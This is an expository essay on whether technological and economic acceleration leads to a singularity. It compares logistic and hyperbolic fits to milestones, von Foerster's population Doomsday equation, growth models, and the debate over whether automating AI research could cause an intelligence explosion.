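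He fitted two curves to the sequence. On the logistic curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next milestones would come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152, after gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. His later papers put the first of these around 2033, 38 years after 1995, his date for the Internet. On the other curve, the gaps were 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years and so on, so every remaining milestone would arrive within 26 years.

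Modis compares the wave with a curve he calls exponential, because each milestone on it adds a fixed multiple of what the previous one added. But in calendar time, each gap between milestones is about 47 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a limited period, as in Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doublings. Modis's test therefore compares a wave with runaway growth and leaves out the case between them, ordinary exponential growth over time.

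The statistics only mildly favoured the wave. Modis reported confidence levels of 70 percent for the logistic fit and 30 percent for the rival curve, and statisticians would not normally reject a curve at 30 percent. He also argued that the rival curve defied common sense, because it would place all the change that can ever happen within the lifetimes of people already born. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his data fit either the first half of a logistic curve or a series of events that ends in a singularity.

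The most common objection to this work is that somebody has to choose the milestones. Critics had already raised it against Modis's first attempt, a list of 20 milestones he drew up with colleagues, and he collected the thirteen lists to answer them. But he wrote the thirteenth himself, partly because the others neglected the twentieth century, except for Sagan's, whose calendar format made the recent dates imprecise. The latest milestones determine whether the curve is bending, so the evidence that it is depends heavily on the judgement of Modis, who was looking for a bend.

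Modis's forecasts have had mixed results. Updating *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* with twenty more years of data, he pointed out that the runaway curve required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. This is good evidence against that particular curve. He still expected the next milestone around 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

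Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then declared AI the milestone and dated it to 2023. By his dates, it came 28 years after the Internet, which is between the 13 years the runaway curve had predicted and the 38 years the logistic curve had predicted. The result is worse for the logistic curve than this suggests, because 38 years was the shortest gap anywhere on it. If AI counts as a milestone, change kept speeding up after the date Modis had given for its maximum.

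For the 2025 paper, Modis fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. He used three of his earlier lists and a fourth generated by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The curve now peaks at about the present, and the next milestone is due between 2050 and 2052. The fit is close, but Modis acknowledges that the milestones before the Renaissance have almost no influence on the curve's shape. The timing of the peak depends on a handful of recent dates, and adding one more has moved it by decades.

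The meaning of the forecast also changed. In 2002 Modis expected complexity to keep growing, but more slowly, which is the first sense of subsiding. In 2025 he writes that complexity itself is at its maximum and will soon decline, which is the third sense. Yet in both papers he fits the same kind of curve to data on the complexity that each milestone adds. Those data could support a forecast of slower growth, but a forecast that complexity will shrink needs evidence of losses.

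Modis offers reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that too many connections make a system rigid. Another is that societies rein in runaway trends, as Modis argues they did with road deaths, AIDS and overpopulation, partly through conscious decisions and partly without them. These mechanisms are plausible and don't depend on the milestones, but they don't give a date for the slowdown.

### The same milestones as a runaway

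Researchers who fit hyperbolas to milestones have similar trouble with dates. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted a curve to a series based on the work of Modis and Kurzweil and found that it reaches infinity in 2058, give or take 18 years. A second series, compiled by the Russian researcher Alexander Panov, gave 2016, give or take three years, which had already passed. They also cite earlier hyperbolas, fitted to the same two series, that reach infinity in 2029 and 2027.

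Much the same events therefore give a maximum around 1990 if the analyst assumes a logistic curve, and infinity in 2029 or 2058 if the analyst assumes a hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues call a reliable date "almost impossible" to estimate, and show that the estimate depends strongly on where the data end. They repeat an older illustration in which Charlemagne, with data up to 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon 30 years ahead.

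A narrow margin of error does not make a predicted date reliable. Their own fit to world economic output reaches infinity in 2048, with a margin of less than five months, while an earlier study of output per person gave 2005. The margin shows how precisely the data fix the date if growth is hyperbolic, but it is not evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

When Bellina and colleagues let the milestones arrive in separate steps instead of continuously, the singularity disappeared. The next milestones then fell around 2045 and 2065, one before and one after the date when the continuous model reaches infinity. They add that their equations include no outside limits, such as scarce resources, and so cannot predict when growth will slow. This counts against Hüsler and Sornette's view that a blow-up date is approximately when the regime changes. Something must stop the curve before that date, but the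 fit gives no reason to expect this shortly before it rather than a century earlier.

### S-curves on top of S-curves

Kurzweil, like Broderick, accepts that every individual technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he expects the combined curve to keep climbing, because engineers move to a new paradigm when an old one nears its limits. In his reply to Kelly, he added that anyone who extends the trend has to check that the next paradigms are available and will not saturate too.

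A stack of S-curves, each with its own ceiling, can level off, climb steadily or run to infinity, depending on how high each curve is and how soon the next begins. Modis found seven smaller S-curves within his own data, from the formation of the galaxy to the rise of science. Each lifted the pace of change to a higher plateau, but he expects the next step to lead down. The engineer Richard Coren instead proposed a "logistic escalation", in which each S-curve is shorter and steeper than the last and the series ends in a singularity.

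Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, doubts that technologies succeed one another so regularly. The web and the mobile phone appeared at about the same time, but outside the United States the phone spread much faster because it was cheaper and easier to learn. He expects many overlapping S-curves of different lengths to produce almost random fluctuations around the long-term trend. If he is right, a slowdown in one technology, even a prominent one, is weak evidence that the whole wave has begun to subside.

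Bettencourt, Lobo, Helbing and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, worked out what it takes to keep such a stack growing. They found that measures of wealth and innovation, such as wages and patents, rise with a city's population to a power of about 1.2, so a city with twice as many people produces about 2.3 times as much. If that output feeds back into growth, an exponent above 1 makes the equation reach infinity at a finite date. No city has unlimited resources, so growth would instead end in stagnation or collapse.

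A major innovation can prevent this by changing the conditions and starting a new cycle, with a new blow-up date. But each new cycle starts with a larger city, which shortens the time to blow-up, so the intervals between innovations must keep shrinking. With an exponent of 1.2 and the other constants unchanged, a city that doubles in size between resets has about 13 percent less time in each cycle than in the last.

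On these figures, even an endless series of cycles would last less than eight times as long as the first one. Resets therefore only postpone the singularity in the model. Eventually people would have to invent, build and adopt a transforming technology within a year, then within a month, and growth would fail when they could not. This is also a reason to expect a wave, since a society that can't innovate ever faster must grow more slowly.

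### A wave that looks like a peak from inside

Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would fail to predict chaotic systems. Energy and matter are also limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Some skills may lack training data, especially those people can't put into words. The explosion may also stall before it reaches any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI systems that began it.

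Some of these ceilings are specific to one paradigm, as in Kurzweil's account, and a new kind of chip or algorithm could lift them, while others would remain no matter what anyone invented. An explosion might therefore pause at one level and resume later, and two explosions that began with different systems might stop at different levels. Ord objects to the common assumption that the process would stop only near perfect rationality.

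He combines a ceiling with the minimum generation time from his earlier argument and gets a path with four phases:

- Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential pace.
- AI takes over more of the research and shortens each round of improvement, so growth becomes super-exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed.
- Capability nears a ceiling and levels off, as on a logistic curve.

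The third phase depends on every round multiplying capability by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Bellina and colleagues describe a similar shift in the number of United States patents, which rose very rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. Nothing comparable to machine-speed research drove that growth, but it shows that an early burst can give way to a steadier pace without a collapse.

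Ord's path is a wave over its whole length, because the rate of change rises, reaches a maximum and falls back. Suppose that capability doubles every two years in the first phase and every month in the third, and that the ceiling is a million times the level at which the third phase begins. Capability then reaches half the ceiling about 20 months into the third phase. At 15 months, the growth rate is still only about 3 percent below its maximum. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes six months, which would look like a vertical line on a fifty-year chart.

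Two years into the third phase, capability would be at 94 percent of its ceiling. If each doubling took a year instead of a month, capability would have only quadrupled by then and would take 20 years to reach half its ceiling.

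## World population, a forecast singularity that did not come

*Doomsday*, a short article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), fitted a hyperbola to world population data and gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date on which the curve reaches infinity. It is a rare case of such a forecast being fitted to real data and published with a date that left others decades to check it. In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to the UN estimate reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

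### An equation for people who cooperate

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois began with biologists' usual assumption that each animal adds less to the population as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This assumption produces a logistic curve, which had fit populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes well.

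People might be different, they suggested, because they can communicate. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is better at removing hazards and improving living conditions. Each person's contribution to growth, meaning births minus deaths per head, then rises with the number of people, N:

contribution per head = a₀N^(1/k)

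Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are positive constants estimated from data. The exponent is greater than 1, so N reaches infinity at a finite date.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

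where t is the year. With k at 0.99, the exponent in the growth equation is about 2.01, so population grows almost exactly in proportion to its own square. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, and the fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the prediction to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. Von Foerster and his coauthors also ran the curve backwards, for fun, and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe by the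 estimate they cited.

Their serious claim was that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, through several revolutions in how people lived, and would probably do so for at least three more. A lack of food would therefore not stop population growth. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

### The rate turned long before the total

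The equation gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, 6.9 billion for 2000 and 26.6 billion for 2020. The table compares these values with historical estimates from DeLong (1998) and, for 2023, the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1750 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | about 6 |
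| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

The equation's estimate was only about 7 percent too high in 1998, forty years after the last of its data. By 2023 it was almost six times the actual population, and for the start of 2026 the equation gives 205 billion people.

The failure looks late and sudden because the table shows total population, but the growth rate began falling a generation earlier. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). The equation's growth rate was only 1.7 percent in 1968 and did not reach 2.1 percent until about 1980. So population was growing faster than forecast when its growth began to slow, and the total took decades to fall behind.

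Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later articles in *Science* on the forecast: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The equation gives 4.7 billion for 1987. Someone who tracked only the total could thus have reported that the forecast was on course almost twenty years after the growth rate had started to fall.

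The curve could not have continued to its end. In 2020 it required population growth of more than 14 percent a year. If women of child-bearing age make up a quarter of the population, each would have had to give birth about every 20 months.

Yakovenko attributes the turn to such a limit. In hyperbolic growth, the time a population takes to grow substantially is about equal to the time left before the singularity, so it was 300 years when 300 years remained. Yakovenko argues that this time cannot fall much below a human lifetime, which resembles Ord's point about a minimum generation time. But such a minimum explains only why the growth rate stopped rising. If nothing else had changed, the population would have kept growing exponentially at the maximum rate. Instead, the rate fell by half.

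His own fit has four stages. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, then somewhat faster than exponentially, and from about 1700 to 2000 it followed a steeper hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. He attributes the steeper growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The fourth stage is the slowdown since 2000, which he describes with a formula from quantum physics that turns the infinity into a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The curve matches population totals since 1700 well but gets the growth rate wrong, putting the fastest growth at about 1.6 percent a year in 1998.

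The predicted peak is also in doubt. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already above it, although Yakovenko fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The formula is almost symmetrical around 2030, so it predicts that population will fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. The symmetry comes from the formula and has no basis in births and deaths. Yakovenko allows that the decline could start a decade or two later, a difference he considers minor on the scale of human history.

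The United Nations (2024) instead expected a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In July 2026, Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* gave the same UN figure for the peak. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect about 9 billion by 2056 if present trends continue, according to a summary of their study in APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

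These forecasts put the population peak at dates more than fifty years apart, even though the growth rate began to fall in 1968. Curve-fitting does little to narrow the range. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, a short modelling note, adds a logistic-style ceiling to von Foerster's growth equation. This removes the singularity, and the resulting curve fits the data reasonably well, but so do curves with several other choices of the constants.

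### Why families had fewer children

Demographers call the change behind these figures the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, which speeds up population growth, and birth rates fall later, which slows it again. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s, according to dpa-AFX, and have about 2.2 today.

The usual explanation combines several causes. When most children survive, parents no longer need to have six to raise three. Girls who stay at school tend to marry later and can earn more, so they lose more income if they leave work to raise a large family. Modern contraception makes it easier for couples to have only the children they want. Pensions make parents less dependent on their children in old age. Children cost more to house and educate in cities than on farms, and they contribute less work. These changes often arrive together and reinforce one another, so it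 is hard to say how much each contributed.

Most of this was friction, because it slowed population growth without being meant to. Governments vaccinated children to save their lives and built schools to educate them. Parents made deliberate choices, but about their own families rather than the world's population. Family-planning programmes were a mixed case, since many aimed both to give women a choice and to reduce births.

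Some governments used coercion to reduce births. India carried out millions of sterilisations during the 1975 to 1977 state of emergency, many of them under pressure, and China limited many couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015. The two countries have more than a third of the world's people, so their policies probably affected the world total. But coercion cannot explain how widespread the decline is. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and found falling fertility in 219 of them, far more than ever had a policy like China's.

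Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a much more centralised approach, a "peoplo-stat" that would control population as a thermostat controls temperature, holding it at a chosen level. They cared more about finding a way to keep the level constant than about what the level was. Keeping it constant meant halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They mentioned legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and the loss of tax deductions as ways to do this. They warned that delay would make the task harder because the gap between births and deaths was widening every minute.

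Average family size has since fallen almost exactly to the level they wanted, mostly by other means. Separate decisions brought it down, but nobody decided where it should settle, and nothing keeps families at two children the way a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. According to APN, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think world fertility in 2026 is probably below the level needed to replace the population, for the first time in history, and they see no sign of it stabilising in any country.

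The turn has also been slow. The UN projects that the world's population will peak more than a century after its growth rate did. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research told dpa-AFX that large generations are still reaching childbearing age. The population therefore keeps growing even though women have fewer children than their mothers' generation did.

World population followed a hyperbola for centuries, and then its growth slowed through millions of separate choices. Those choices had decades to take effect because a human generation lasts decades. The same kind of adjustment could come too late in a process whose rounds last months.

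### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's idea of coalitions only vaguely explained why larger populations grow faster. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise explanation by combining two premises. As Collins (2013) summarises them in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, the first is that more people have more ideas. The second is that the level of technology limits how many people can live, because a poor society soon turns any extra income into extra people.

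Ideas matter so much in this model because people can share them without using them up. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. A population twice as large can produce twice as many ideas, and each idea can benefit everyone.

In its simplest form, the model needs two equations. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of people, with c and g as constants:

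N = cA

(dA/dt)/A = gN

The first equation makes population rise in step with technology, so the two have the same percentage growth rate. The second makes that rate proportional to population. Together they give

dN/dt = gN²

This is nearly the same growth law that von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Kremer also tested it on societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

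DeLong notes that, by Kremer's calculations, the growth rate stayed roughly proportional to population until 1950. DeLong's own figures match that pattern only loosely. Growth averaged about 0.04 percent a year in the first millennium and 0.5 percent between 1750 and 1850, so the rate rose almost twelvefold while average population rose between four- and fivefold. This fits Yakovenko's finding that population growth became about four times as fast around 1700, so a single hyperbola for the whole of history is too simple.

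The demographic transition broke the loop's link between income and population. New ideas still made people richer, but richer people began having fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, argues that in the most plausible models, new ideas get harder to find, so even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth can become super-exponential if greater output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. Without that link, these models give no reason to expect the acceleration to resume.

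### From population to output

Total economic output kept growing quickly for longer than population did, partly because poorer countries such as China were catching up. Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He thought output reflected the capacity to innovate better than population did.

He explained the feedback with an example. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Four times the output funds four times the investment, so over the next generation each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first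 generation and ninefold in the second.

Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Roodman found that an explosion becomes the normal result once societies can invest in technology as they do in factories, and that it can happen even if ideas are getting harder to find.

For his forecast, Roodman used a simpler model in which output drives its own growth and random shocks represent plagues, wars and depressions. He ran 10,000 simulations starting in 2019. The median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹. A later version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), again finds a median of 2047.

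That tiny probability holds only if the model has the right form, as Roodman acknowledges. His own check, which predicted each observation from the ones before it, gives a reason to doubt that form. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above the middle of the predicted range, while all four observations since 1990 were low. Population growth also slowed for decades before the total fell clearly below von Foerster's curve. Roodman does not conclude that the acceleration is over, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and this one could be a pause lasting a century.

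Roodman expects output to stay finite, as in Ord's growth by rounds, because real innovations take time to spread, though it could still become enormous. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He also pointed out that the model keeps people's responses fixed, while real people change their behaviour when circumstances change, as they did in the demographic transition. He takes the infinities as evidence that the path of human development is unstable, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

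### Workers that can be copied

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, connects AI to von Foerster's curve. He argues that technology accelerated because population did, and that the trend toward a singularity ended when population growth slowed. Industrial machinery partly made up for the slower population growth, but societies became less able to turn greater wealth into more researchers. AI could restore that ability, because money can buy computers that could run artificial researchers.

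In Kremer's model, greater income would pay for more AI workers instead of more children, replacing the broken link between income and population growth. More workers would produce more ideas, which would raise income again. If the number of AI workers rises in step with technology, Kremer's two equations again give dN/dt = gN², with N now counting those workers.

The new loop could also run much faster. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, but developers can copy a trained AI system as quickly as they can copy a file and find a computer to run it. Developing a better system still takes time, and a thousand copies of one system may have much the same ideas, so they are unlikely to produce as many new ideas as a thousand independent inventors. The copies also need chips and electricity. Hyperbolic growth could return this way, but the argument does not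 establish how strong the feedback would be.

It also removes what slowed population growth. Parents bear much of the cost of another child, and as they grew richer they chose to have fewer children. A company that earns more from an AI worker than the worker costs to run has a reason to run another. As long as that is true, companies' separate choices would speed this loop up, whereas parents' choices slowed population growth. Anyone who expects AI to repeat the demographic transition has to explain why the owners of AI systems would come to want fewer of them.

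## Whether AI research can drive a runaway

AI workers could do many jobs, including designing better AI. Each generation of AI systems could then do the research that produces the next, so the loop between workers and ideas would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow. Arguments for a sudden peak usually rely on this shorter loop.

### Chalmers's argument

Good went in a single step from a machine that can design better machines to an intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, divided the step into premises:

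- There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
- Therefore there will be AI++.

The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers supports with a proportionality thesis. It holds that a more intelligent designer is always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, the gains compound. After 24 rounds, intelligence has grown almost tenfold.

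Equal percentage gains in rounds of equal length produce only exponential growth, and the proportionality thesis promises neither larger gains nor shorter rounds.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is brief. He says that small differences in design ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

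Chalmers also made every premise conditional on the absence of interference, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He thought the main obstacles would probably involve motivation rather than capacity. He therefore accepts much of the sudden-peak view but leaves a large role for deliberate damping.

### Smarter engineers, harder tasks

In 1998 Robin Hanson pointed out that arguments of this kind tacitly assume that improvements don't get harder to make. He considered an engineer whose only job is to make itself 1 percent smarter, over and over. If the job stays equally hard, the engineer finishes each round sooner than the last, and its intelligence reaches infinity on a finite date. But engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the job gets harder. Hanson compared this to schooling, where students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable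 ideas first and further study eventually adds less. He also noted that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) builds a wider case on the same point. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude.

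Thorstad's first evidence is the falling productivity of research. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

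He adds that one bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the computation becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

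He objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. It may show that the proportionality thesis held then, but an explosion needs it to hold through many rounds of improvement. He also argues that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers.

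### What the objections leave open

Falling research productivity slows a runaway, but it stops one only if it outweighs the growth in the number of researchers. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace doubled only about four times. If each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the research workforce, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need for them. Chips could not do that research, and making more of them required new factories. Still, the example Thorstad uses to show that ideas get harder to find also shows that the effect can be modest compared with the gains.

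His evidence of merely linear progress depends partly on the scale. Researchers rate chess programs by Elo score, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. So a program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. This objection does not apply to weather forecasts, for which a gain in accuracy has a more natural meaning.

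The distinction between local and global evidence is sound, and it matches Ord's point that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm singular growth. Such measurements also cannot rule it out, because a feedback loop that looks too weak today may become stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

The two sides are also arguing about claims of different strength. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Such an acceleration could run into diminishing returns long before it produced a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice. It would not refute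 Thorstad's main argument, but it could still happen faster than a legislature could respond.

### The condition for a runaway

Economists can put Hanson's objection into an equation. In the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve is divided by 2^β.

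With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. The loop closes if AI systems do the research. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work the AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Research labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the familiar growth law with exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth runs away.

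Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, which raises research output by a factor of 1.52 after allowing for duplication. But each further percentage gain becomes 1.32 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 15 percent with every doubling. If β is 0.8 instead, each percentage gain becomes 1.74 times as hard, and the growth rate falls by 13 percent with every doubling.

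Forethought, a research organisation, writes the same condition as λ/β > 1. In its papers it calls this ratio r, which is easy to confuse with the exponent r in the general growth law. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. At a ratio of 1.5, doubling the total effort makes the software almost three times as efficient. This gain supplies more new labour than the next doubling of effort requires.

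The equation has no generation time, so its growth reaches infinity in cases where growth through real rounds of research would not. It also describes growth in efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the number of artificial researchers multiplies while each one may stay as clever as before. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence.

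### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate the ratio from the period when people did the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate requires only two growth rates. If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

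They base efficiency on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. For research effort, they note that staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips a little more than threefold. On these figures, efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the ratio is 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

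In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the ratio stayed at this level and nothing else got in the way. They stress that the uncertainty is substantial.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the single ratio with two. He objects that the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only a share of research tasks. Progress makes AI more efficient at those tasks and also increases the share it can do.

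A runaway requires progress in both efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do slow the whole process. If the share grows without gains in efficiency, the company spreads the same number of artificial researchers over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the share of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

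That 49 percent suggests that the data do not settle the matter. The uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produces an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten.

The model also shows that Thorstad's tenfold limit depends on the assumption that no amount of extra work on the automated nine-tenths of tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the rest. Tadepalli allows some substitution, as when researchers who can easily run a thousand simulations need fewer expert judgements. With his central value for that effect, automating nine-tenths of the tasks could raise research output up to about 370-fold, given unlimited artificial labour. The remaining tasks still limit output, but at a much higher level, and that limit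 rises whenever AI learns to do more of them.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI companies need computing power to run artificial researchers, train new systems and test ideas in experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only the first use, so his 49 percent figure leaves out any slowdown from a shortage of chips for training and experiments.

That assumption is disputed, because AI research needs a lot of computing power for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If chips were scarce, most of a million artificial researchers might be unable to run the experiments they needed.

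In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could make progress by putting more thought into each experiment. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and there extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Both models rest on limited data about wages and computing, so the answer depends mainly on whether one already believes that experiments have to grow in this way.

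The evidence for that belief is mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research might improve such predictions. However, one study found that algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at a small scale. Many improvements therefore seem to help only when a company also has more computing power.

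Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Let T be the computing power for training and A the quality of the algorithms, and let capability equal T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10, after which capability stays at 100. But they also suggest that engineers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, engineers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they had.

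Other limits could produce a spurt instead of a runaway. Suppose a calculation has two parts that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that part comes to take no time, the whole calculation is only twice as fast. Data may be another limit. Companies have made up for a limited supply of human writing by letting systems practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, but progress in biology may depend on slower feedback from the real world.

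### What the loop had achieved by late 2026

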